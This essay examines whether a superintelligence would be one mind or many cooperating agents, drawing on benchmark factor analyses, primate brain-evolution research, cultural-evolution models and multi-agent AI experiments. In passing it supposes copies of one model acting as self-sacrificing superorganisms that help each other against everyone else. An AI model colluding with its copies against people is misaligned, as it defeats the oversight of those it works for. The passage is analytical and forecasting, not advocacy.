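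*AI as Social Technology* offers a good explanation of why human intelligence would be collective. It draws on the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who emphasised how little information one person can process compared with the complexity of the world. People therefore build institutions that simplify the world for them. Macaques do something similar when they exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough consensus about who would win a fight, so no monkey has to remember every encounter. Markets and bureaucracies simplify the world for millions of people, and the economic historian Brad DeLong calls the result an "anthology intelligence".

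However, Simon's explanation starts from the limits of human minds. If people need institutions because they can process so little information, a system that could process far more would presumably need less help from others. It would still need some, because nothing can keep track of the whole world. We can't work out how much from the concept of intelligence, and the amount probably differs between, say, proving theorems and running a country.

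Even if intelligence is collective, a larger group does not necessarily have more of it. Hutter considers a simulated society that uses extra computing power only to add members. No individual in it becomes more intelligent, and he thinks the society as a whole may or may not. An ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, he argues, but nobody knows whether colonies would keep getting more intelligent as they grew without limit.

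Ryle's example is also a problem for the critics. Someone who says that superintelligence will be "a society, not a mind" may be making the same mistake as a visitor who concludes that Oxford has colleges but no university. The university exists, owns land and can expel students, although it is nothing more than its parts. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about companies and states, which have a single legal standing and act in ways that no member fully controls.

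Ryle noted that a shopper cannot buy a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves as three separate things. He thought it just as absurd to say that a woman came home "either in a flood of tears or else in a sedan-chair". If a superintelligent mind could be many agents working closely together, then asking "one mind or many agents?" is the same kind of mistake. Believers in the single-mind picture can also make it, if they expect a trillion agents and count the mind those agents make up as one more thing.

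### Does "one mind" mean anything for software?

If an agent splits into two copies at noon, and the copies work separately for an hour and then merge their memories to become one agent again, it is hard to say how many minds there are at half past twelve. The answer depends on whether we count running programs, sets of goals or something else, just as it does for a company that runs thousands of copies of one model. Kelly's list of possible minds includes several similar puzzles, such as a hive of very smart minds that doesn't know it is a hive, and a mind that clones itself and stays united with its clones.

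This version of the charge rests on a real weakness in the single-mind picture, because people who predict "one mind" rarely say what would count as two. But a claim can be vague without being senseless. If John is of middling height, there may be no fact about whether he is tall, yet the sentence "John is tall" is still meaningful. The number of mountains in Switzerland depends on how deep a dip must be to separate two peaks, but Switzerland has more mountains than Denmark on any sensible rule.

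Defenders can also restate the forecast without the word "mind". They might say that one set of goals will control most of the world's computing power, or that all the copies of one model will help each other against everyone else. Hutter similarly suggests that if, to keep the peace, a virtual society greatly restricted its members' privacy and freedom, we might do better to view it as a single organism or a collective mind. On this approach, unity depends on how the parts behave towards each other, which we could in principle observe.

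Critics of the single-mind picture can ask its defenders to define what counts as one mind, but they need a definition too. Evans and colleagues predict that most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion will be non-biological. If nobody can count minds in software, neither that prediction nor the single-mind picture has a clear meaning.

### Do AI abilities rise and fall together?

None of the three versions shows that the single-mind picture is senseless, so whether "intelligence" is a useful word for AI depends on the facts. Alexander accepts this, and says that "strength" would be a worthless concept if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights. He points out that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. That is close to the correlation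 of 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands.

Several researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI. They collect many models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) and use factor analysis or a related method to see how much of the difference between models one hidden quantity could explain. Psychologists have done this with human test scores since Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, in 1904.

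The results mostly favour a general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 29 models in which the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. It also describes a study by Ilić and Gignac, who found that one factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores and named it "Artificial General Ability". In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks, one factor explains 75%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the five were completely unrelated.

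The 90% figure probably overstates the strength of the general factor. It comes from five tests, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also compares a sixth, MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge and had almost no correlation (0.04) with HumanEval, a programming test. The factor's apparent strength depends on which tests are included, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own strong factor partly as a warning that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Most benchmarks resemble exams, and they give little evidence of whether a model that is good at mathematics is also good at managing people.

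The research group Epoch AI goes further and ranks models by a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assigns each model a capability level and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the scores. It is useful for comparing models tested on different benchmarks, but the method assumes one main dimension of capability from the start, so the ranking alone is not evidence that there is one.

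Another, more mundane reason AI abilities would rise together is that the models in these studies differ enormously in size, training data and age. Similarly, among children between five and fifteen, those with larger vocabularies tend to be older and so run faster. Alexander thinks the pattern matters more than this suggests, because researchers spent decades on special methods for language and vision, and then OpenAI did better by training one large network on more data with more computing power. The AI researcher Richard Sutton calls this the "bitter lesson". If larger networks, more data and more computing power improve nearly every ability, then treating intelligence as one thing was a useful simplification for anyone building AI.

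It may become less useful as developers put more work into particular skills. To judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, we need to know whether a system that gets better at AI research also gets better at persuasion, strategy or biology, or can at least build systems that do. We can't learn this from correlations across different models. A better experiment would be to train one model further on AI research alone and then test its other abilities.

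An average can also hide a weakness that keeps a system from beating humans at everything. System B has a higher average than the human expert but is far worse at visual perception. The example is plausible, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote in February 2026 that AI systems struggled to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably.

A strong general factor is compatible with such gaps because it describes how models differ from one another, not how they compare with people. If every model were worse than people at vision, but the models that did better on other tasks were slightly less bad at it, the correlations would still be high. The gaps may also close, so relying on them would be risky.

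Governments would run into practical trouble if they used a single number to regulate AI. Suppose the law limited how capable a model could be, as measured by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

A company might keep its models' perplexity within the limit while further training made them much better at programming or at breaking into computers. A regulator would probably do better to set a separate limit for each ability that worries it, which wouldn't require deciding how intelligent the system is overall.

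## What evolution and human history show about how intelligence grows

Evans and colleagues base much of their forecast on the claim that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit, not from "an upgrade to individual cognitive hardware". The last ten thousand years fit this claim well. People took up farming, built cities and invented writing and law, while their brains did not grow and probably shrank a little.

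The few million years before that fit badly. The brain tripled in size between the australopithecines, small-brained ancestors who walked upright, and modern humans. Whatever caused that growth, it improved individual brains.

Evans and colleagues could reply that social life caused brains to improve. They write that primate intelligence "scaled with social group size, not habitat difficulty". If so, larger groups came first and better brains followed. But better brains would still have been part of the leap in intelligence, so this reply would not show that groups can make the leap without them.

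### Groups, fruit and primate brains

The claim about group size comes from the social brain hypothesis of Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist at Oxford. In 1992 he compared 38 genera of primates and found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex, its outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain. He argued that keeping track of allies and rivals takes a lot of brainpower. He extended the pattern to humans and got a natural group size of about 150, now known as Dunbar's number.

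DeCasien, Williams and Higham challenged this in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), which used a much larger sample of 144 species. After they allowed for body size and for how closely the species were related, fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, and no measure of social life predicted brain size. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has to be peeled, so finding and eating it may take more thought. It also supplies more energy, and brains use a lot of it.

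In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien describes how two conflicting studies led her to the subject. One had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other had found them in species where several males and several females mate with one another. Both findings were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis, but a hypothesis that fits either result doesn't predict very much.

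In *The social brain hypothesis*, Dunbar (2024) answers that all but five of more than 50 published analyses agree with him. He thinks the exceptions use the wrong method, because looking for the best predictor of brain size finds what limits it, such as the food needed to run a large brain. He prefers path analysis, which compares possible chains of cause and effect. In four such analyses, large groups favoured large brains, which favoured a richer diet.

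Dunbar is right that a limit on brain growth is different from a reason for it. But path analysis also works from correlations among species, so it can't settle which came first. His count also makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 studies and found a link between social life and brain size relative to body size in only 7 of the 15 that looked for one.

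Their review does suggest why researchers keep disagreeing. All six studies that measured the neocortex against the rest of the brain found a link with social life, while diet went with the size of the whole brain relative to the body. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, found a similar split when they tried every combination of six predictors on 40 species. Each predictor appeared in 32 statistical models of whole-brain size and 32 of neocortex size, and body weight was in all of them:

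| Predictor | Significant for whole brain | Significant for neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in the diet | 26 of 32 models | 0 of 32 |
| Number of females in the group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Lifespan | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |

Wartel and colleagues concluded that the evidence doesn't justify singling out any of these explanations. When they used updated figures for diet, DeCasien's link between fruit and brain size was no longer significant. When they kept her other data but used different brain measurements, group size became significant. They also recalculated Dunbar's number using more data and accounting for how species are related. Their estimate was 22, with a margin of error from a tiny fraction of one person to about 310 million people.

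Later work partly supports both the dietary and the social explanations of primate brain size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, studied 128 species with a method that allows brains to lag behind changes in a species' way of life. Leaf-eating species tended to have smaller brains, and species with complex mating systems tended to have larger ones. Larger groups went with slightly smaller brains, though this effect seems to come entirely from lemurs and their close relatives. Body size alone accounts for about 80% of the variation in brain size, so the dispute over diet and social life concerns the remaining fifth. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of that remainder.

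Some animals have large brains and almost no social life. Most cephalopods live largely alone and die after breeding once, and some eat each other. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Species that live in shallow water or on the seafloor had larger brains, and sociality made no measurable difference. Fish may be different, since *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* found support within a species for Dunbar's hypothesis that social life favors larger brains. The claim that social life and "not habitat difficulty" makes brains grow is therefore wrong as a general account, though social life may well have mattered in primates.

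### A model of human brain growth

Other species may also be a poor guide to humans. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models the human case directly. Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn more skills, which bring in more energy, but it also uses more energy. She uses her skills on four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair.

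González-Forero and Gardner tried different mixtures of these challenges to find which produced human-sized bodies and brains. The best mixture was 60% alone against nature, 30% cooperation against nature, 10% competition between groups and no competition between individuals. More cooperation led to smaller brains, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills instead of learning everything themselves. Heavy competition often made food so hard to get that growing a large brain was no longer worthwhile.

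The percentages are the settings that made the simulated adults the right size, not measurements of how our ancestors spent their days. A different model might need different settings. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, called ecology the clear winner within the model but pointed out that the model leaves out the dynamics of culture.

This omission matters because the result that seems to favour ecology also seems to depend on culture. The model produced human-sized brains only when learning remained useful as skill increased. More brain tissue wastes energy if a forager soon learns everything useful that she can work out alone, but it may be worth having if she can keep learning from what other people know.

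*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) used a later version of the model and found that natural selection need not have favoured large brains directly. In the simulation, large brains evolved as a by-product of selection for fertility, under conditions that included a difficult environment and what looks like accumulating culture. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) compared this version with fossils. The model matched the adult sizes of several human species well, but it matched some of the routes to those sizes poorly. For example, the simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swung between 400 grams and almost a kilogram.

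González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also note that human brain growth is in effect a single data point. It happened in one lineage, and nobody can rerun it. This should make everyone less confident about what it shows, including Yudkowsky when he compares chimpanzees and humans.

### The cultural ratchet

Evans and colleagues make a stronger case about culture. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only forwards. People copy an invention faithfully enough to keep it, someone improves it, and the next generation starts from the improved version. Chimpanzees also have traditions, but these rarely build on one another.

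In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived well in the same place, partly on the spore cases of a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate nardoo too, but didn't prepare it in the way that makes it safe. Both men died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills were no less intelligent than their hosts, but they lacked knowledge that no individual could have worked out in a few weeks.

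In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues looked for the source of this difference by testing 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On problems about space, quantities and cause and effect, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes about a third. The comparison was not quite fair, because the experimenters were all human and only the children were dealing with their own species. Still, it suggests that young humans differ from other apes mainly in their talent for learning from others.

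This helps the social argument, but the talent belongs to each child, and gathering a thousand chimpanzees together would not start a cultural ratchet. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, modelled how brains and culture might have grown together. In their model, larger brains store more knowledge, and more knowledge makes larger brains more useful. As Basava and colleagues explain, most conditions in the model favour animals that learn mainly by themselves. Social learning grows rapidly and feeds on itself only in a narrow range of conditions, which must include accurate copying and a variety of people to learn from. On this account, better brains and a new social unit each made the other worth having, so it makes little sense to ask which one produced the human leap.

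### Do larger populations have better tools?

If knowledge accumulates through copying, larger populations might accumulate more of it. Henrich set out the reasoning in a 2004 model. Suppose *N* people all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most attempts fall short of the original, but a few turn out better. The average change in skill per generation is then

Δ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

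where α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much the copies vary. A larger population makes it more likely that at least one copy will beat the original, and everyone in the next generation can learn from that person. If α is nine times β, a population of 10,000 improves and one of 4,000 slowly loses the skill. The dividing line is about 4,550.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its population was perhaps 4,000 when Europeans arrived. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and caught fish, but later ones stopped doing both. Henrich argued that isolation had left too few people to maintain difficult skills. But people also drop skills they no longer need, and one island is not enough evidence to decide between the two explanations.

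In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies in Oceania, counting the kinds of tools each used to get food from the sea. Larger populations had more kinds, and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii's population was 250 times as large, but it had only five to six times as many kinds of tools. One would expect roughly this modest an increase from a formula that uses the logarithm of population.

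Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected the whole argument in 2016. They pointed out that people in small societies learn many skills from their parents rather than from the best craftsman on the island, so the key assumption of Henrich's model may be false. They also cited studies of hunter-gatherers in which environmental risk predicted toolkit complexity but population size did not.

Ten islands are too few to settle the question. A larger population probably helps when knowledge circulates freely and good ideas are hard to find. Where most people learn at home, a population of 100,000 may work more like thousands of separate small populations.

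### Are some groups more intelligent than others?

Researchers can separate the quality of a group from its size, wealth and luck more easily in experiments than in history, at least for small groups. In a 2010 study cited by Evans and colleagues, Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a variety of tasks, including puzzles, negotiations and moral judgements. They found a general factor that explained about 43% of the variation in performance across the tasks. It correlated weakly with the members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns fairly evenly in conversation.

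If this is right, a group's intelligence depends more on how its members work together than on how clever they are, which is close to what Evans and colleagues believe. Two 2017 papers cast doubt on it. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed data from several studies and found little support for a general factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran new studies and concluded that individual IQ explained most of the difference between groups.

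Woolley and several colleagues answered in 2021 with a larger analysis of more than 5,000 people in over 1,300 groups. It again found a general factor, and how the groups worked together predicted it better than individual skill did. This is the strongest evidence so far that the factor exists, although it comes from researchers who had proposed it. It is still uncertain how much of the factor reflects the members' own intelligence.

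Even the original result only weakly supports a forecast about societies. The groups were small and lasted a few hours at most, and their members differed far less in ability than a person and a superintelligence would. Good teamwork that can make up for a few IQ points might not make up for a much larger gap.

### Cells, bodies and colonies

Evans and colleagues also place AI in the much longer history of major evolutionary transitions. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used this term for the rare occasions when a new and larger unit of life appeared. In 1995 they listed eight, including the complex cell, the multicellular body, the insect colony and human society with language. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, describes their common features. The parts specialise, new ways of storing and passing on information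 appear, and parts that could once reproduce independently can afterwards do so only as members of the whole.

This last feature is awkward for the plural view. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria, but they have lost most of their genes and can no longer survive alone. The trillions of cells in a human body all descend from one fertilised egg, and nearly all of their lineages end when the body dies. An animal's immune system destroys many of the cells that start to multiply at the body's expense, and cancer develops when it fails. The transition to multicellular life is a strong precedent for the single-mind picture, because it began with separate cells and eventually produced animals that each have one brain.

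Human society is the transition that looks most like a city, but it fits the definition least well because people still have children as individuals. Agüera y Arcas stresses how dependent city dwellers have become, contrasting them with the Pirahã of the Amazon, who can walk into the jungle with no tools and return three days later with food. He argues that New Yorkers could no more survive alone than one of their own cells could. But unlike a liver cell, a New Yorker can move to Lagos, find a new job and raise a family there.

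The transition that AI most resembles depends on which agents are involved. Copies of one model share an origin, as the cells of a body do, and developers can already delete or replace them. Shulman's superorganisms of self-sacrificing copies are closer to a body than to a city. Agents from rival companies don't share an origin. A partnership between humans and AI would join two very different kinds of thing, as the complex cell did. Evans and colleagues welcome such partnerships, but one of the partners in the complex cell permanently lost its independence.

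The analogy doesn't prove that AI will consolidate, either. An ant colony has shared interests but no central brain, so even a complete merger of interests need not produce one mind. Bacteria still live alongside complex cells, and solitary insects alongside colonies, so a few tightly unified AI systems might exist among billions of independent agents. Natural selection also took a very long time to align the interests of the parts, whereas AI developers and their customers choose how agents work together, for reasons of profit, safety or convenience.

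### What changes when minds can be copied

Henrich's formula shows how different software is from everything in this history. People copy each other poorly, so α is large and a small population can lose what it knows. A copied program is identical to the original, so α is zero and there is no minimum population, which means that even a single system with a good backup would never lose a skill.

Exact copying also removes the variation that leads to improvements. If every copy does the same thing, β is zero as well, and a million copies learn no more than one. Developers would have to give the copies different tasks, information or methods. This supports Evans and colleagues' call for diversity, but one company could supply that diversity within its own system.

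Henrich's model suggests that fast sharing could do more for AI than a large population. If α is zero, going from a thousand copies to a million only roughly doubles the improvement per generation in the formula, from about 7.5β to 14.4β. Humans take about 25 years to raise and teach the next generation. If AI copies could test an improvement and share it within an hour, they would get through more than 200,000 rounds in that time. However, Henrich did not design the model for machines, and improvements would surely get harder to find.

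It is also much easier to enlarge an AI than it was for our ancestors to evolve larger brains. A child's brain uses up to two-thirds of the body's resting energy, according to Grabowski and colleagues. A species that evolved larger brains had to find the extra food and survive a longer childhood. An AI company can build a larger network if it can pay for the chips and electricity. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compare the increase in neurons during human evolution to the growth of artificial networks that has driven recent progress in AI.

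The last ten thousand years are good evidence of how much a society can achieve while its members' brains stay the same. But no human group has ever had a member who could pass on everything they had learned to all the others, so we cannot learn from history whether such a group would remain a society or become more like a single organism.

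## Whether many agents reason better than one

Where historical evidence doesn't settle the question, researchers can compare groups of AI agents with a single agent on the same task. They have also looked for signs of a group inside a single model, and Evans and colleagues base their premise about internal debate on that work.

### The debate inside one model

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did when it got the answer right. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models, including one closely related to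 each reasoning model.

Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the working and marked four behaviours typical of conversation: asking a question and answering it, changing perspective, setting opposing views against each other, and reconciling them. Its marks agreed fairly well with a human rater's, at 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The reasoning models behaved like this far more often. After Kim and colleagues allowed for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it was still 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of a related ordinary model, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. The gaps were larger for QwQ-32B. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a melodramatic sentence about hatred and fire, the judge identified seven voices, including one that proposed bolder wording and one that objected to adding anything that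 wasn't in the original, but it found only one voice in the ordinary model's attempt.

To test whether conversation makes a model more accurate, Kim and colleagues altered a model's internal activity as it solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle required reaching a target number, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. (One answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They picked a feature that responds to words like "Oh!" when a speaker is surprised or has just realised something. Strengthening this feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

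They also ran a reinforcement-learning experiment on small models, using the same kind of puzzle and a task about spotting misinformation. They rewarded the models only for correct answers in the right format, yet the models began to question themselves and change perspective more often. Models first trained on examples written as dialogues improved faster during reinforcement learning than those first trained on monologues, especially early on.

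The reinforcement-learning result is the more convincing of the two, because the training did not reward conversation. But an early lead suggests only that dialogue helps a model learn good reasoning quickly, not that good reasoning consists of dialogue.

The steering result is harder to interpret. The steered model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and had learned from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, so the effect might be smaller in a model that already reasons well. The effect on accuracy was also asymmetric. Strengthening the feature raised the scores for changing perspective and for conflict by 1.2 and 1.1. Weakening it lowered them by about as much, 1.0 and 1.3, but reduced accuracy by only 3.3 points. If conflict between voices were solving the puzzles, weakening it should have reduced accuracy more.

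People also write "Oh!" and "Wait" when they notice a mistake, even when they aren't talking to anyone, and the steered model checked its work much more often. In their statistical breakdown, Kim and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits and count the rest as a direct effect of the feature. That effect could be debate or something they didn't measure.

The voices are labels that the judge assigned. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers followed the true numbers closely. It attributed 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the judge can find several speakers where there are several, but not that it would report only one if it read the rough notes of a mathematician working alone, who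 might repeatedly write "but that can't be right".

A single network produces all the voices, so the debate could equally be one mind thinking carefully, as Evans and colleagues accept. Kim and colleagues cite thinkers who regard all individual human thought as a conversation that people have learned to hold silently. On that view, "society" and "one mind" hardly conflict as descriptions, and we can't tell from the finding which a superintelligence would be.

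### Tasks that teams do well and badly

If one model can argue with itself, a team of separate agents has to offer something more. Ten agents working for an hour do ten hours of work in total, so a fair test gives the single agent ten hours too.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tests 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams did well at financial analysis, where one agent can study sales while another studies costs. They did badly at planning in the video game Minecraft, where each item a player makes uses up materials that later steps need. According to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*, which covers an earlier version with 180 combinations, extra agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent could complete about 45% of a task. Mistakes also multiplied up to 17 times faster than with one agent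 when team members worked without sharing information, and about four times faster under a coordinator.

Later studies ran similar tests on customer service (*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, 2026), household chores in a text-based game (*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, 2026), and planning routes for robots (*Local Work, Global Progress*, 2026).

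| Task | Team's result compared with one agent's | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 81% better | Equal |
| Minecraft planning | 39% to 70% worse | Equal |
| Telecom customer service | 12% of cases solved, against 34% | Same spending limit |
| Airline customer service | 45% of cases solved, against 43% | Same spending limit |
| Household chores | 74% success for both | Team had two to three times as much |
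| Robot routes | Good enough in 39 of 40 runs, against 32 | Team cost about 40% more |

Without a budget limit, the telecom team did as well as the single agent, so it had probably been using up its budget on coordination. The robot team's advantage grew with the size of the job. When the robots had two floors to cover, the team met its targets in 19 runs and the single agent in 9.

The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that a single agent almost always matched or beat five kinds of team on multi-step reasoning questions when given the same compute budget. The researchers think this happens because each handover between agents can lose information. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the text the agents had to read.

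Teams of agents help when the work divides into parts or when there is too much for one agent to keep track of. These results don't suggest that agents gain much just from talking to each other.

Many of the tests also used models that had not been trained to cooperate. OpenAI's Noam Brown has said that earlier reasoning models were trained to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models in groups, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Results from 2025 may therefore underestimate what teams of models can do now.

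### Ten teams of ten

The most informative comparison is *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026). Agents worked for 12 hours on each of 12 difficult tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing a computer-checkable proof. The study compared 100 agents working individually, as ten separate teams of ten, and as one team of 100. A program scored every attempt, and only the best score counted.

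Ten teams of ten beat 100 individuals on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100, the ten teams beat it by 8% to 30%. On the proof task, the best individual scored 19 out of 100 and the best team 55.

Wang and colleagues explain this with some simple statistics. If the scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* attempts will on average score

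μ + σ*a*

where *a* depends only on *N*. It is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a task about classifying the points in a network, individuals averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. So the formula predicts:

- best of 100 individuals: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7
- best of ten teams: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

Individuals get more attempts, but cooperation raises the average score by more than the individuals gain from those extra attempts. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so its expected score is just its average. That average fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. The formula is rough because scores often don't follow a bell curve, but it correctly predicted the winner on 9 of the 12 tasks.

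This gives Evans and colleagues some support, since several independent groups did better than one large collective. But every agent was a copy of the same model, and a single company could run all ten teams. The method also needs a program that can recognise the best answer, and no such program exists for choosing a legal strategy or a research question.

The results give less support to Evans and colleagues' advice that designers copy the roles and hierarchies of human teams. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning the work, the teams did worse. *Agensh* (2026) describes groups in which every agent received the same instructions. In groups of 128, the agents began to specialise without being told to and chose reviewers for their relevant experience. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to design agent teams as carefully as they design companies.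 He says in *The Dot and the Swarm*, published on One Useful Thing, that he was wrong and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do".

Groups of agents don't always organise themselves well. In an informal test, 50 agents had three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. Even if agents can learn to divide up work efficiently, we might still want courts and auditors to prevent abuses.

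### When every agent makes the same mistake

Adding agents helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and two co-authors compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

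A standard formula shows how much this matters when agents vote or average their estimates. If *n* agents are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth only

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are worth between three and four, and a million are worth five. With a correlation of 0.5, a million are worth two. Copies of one model that have read the same material could easily be more alike than that. The voices inside a single model's reasoning have the same problem, since a debate can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

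Groups can also go wrong by disagreeing. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard showed each agent a small part of a national flag and had the group discuss which country's flag it was. Groups of 16 did best, according to Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report on the study. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that teams combining different models did better than teams built from one. This supports Evans and colleagues' case for diversity, although Elliot Kim and colleagues' results suggest that buying models from several companies will provide less diversity than one might hope.

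Shared errors do less damage when a computer can check the answers. If a million copies search for a proof, only one needs to succeed, because the checker discards the failures. But all of the copies could overlook the same idea.

### Naam's ladder

In an October 2026 essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that extra agents add much more speed than ability. A large team may solve many problems sooner but may not be able to solve much harder ones.

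His argument ranks the ways output could grow with the number of agents, from the highest returns to the lowest. In the first case, doubling the number of agents more than doubles the output. In the second, it exactly doubles the output. The third is a power law, in which output grows as the number of agents raised to some power less than 1. The fourth is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output. In the last, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

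If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.2, doubling output takes 32 times as many agents (2^(1/0.2) = 2⁵ = 32). A million agents then produce about 16 times as much as one, and doubling that output takes 32 million.

Naam thinks the clearest evidence on large teams suggests that the returns to adding members are logarithmic or worse. He contrasts this with forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assume in their model that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6 times. Naam uses the contrast to support his view that the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself.

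Other evidence fits his claim about speed. Understanding AI describes a test in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in which most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up when given more time. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that a team's speed-up grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, much as it does for human teams. If that held for 10,000 agents, they would work between 100 and about 630 times as fast as one. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that on timed research tasks, groups of up to eight hired agents beat a single agent at every time limit except three minutes, when planning took up too much of the time.

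But Naam's evidence is weaker than his conclusion requires. He admits he would like more data, and his chart runs to a billion agents although most experiments stop at about a hundred. Many of the results are also scores out of 100, which can't show a thousandfold gain however good the team is. Chan and colleagues' figure of 2.6 refers to a stock of labour that reflects the quality of researchers as well as their number, so evidence about adding more agents tests only part of their assumption.

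Some evidence favors teams of agents. Understanding AI reports that researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found teams scoring higher than single agents on some tests, even when the single agents had plenty of time, and that a single agent could not do one of the tasks at all. An essay from Epoch AI argues that progress depends partly on "parallelization technology", the means of dividing up work and combining the results. Better parallelization technology would let a project use more agents productively, so returns could improve and today's exponents may not last.

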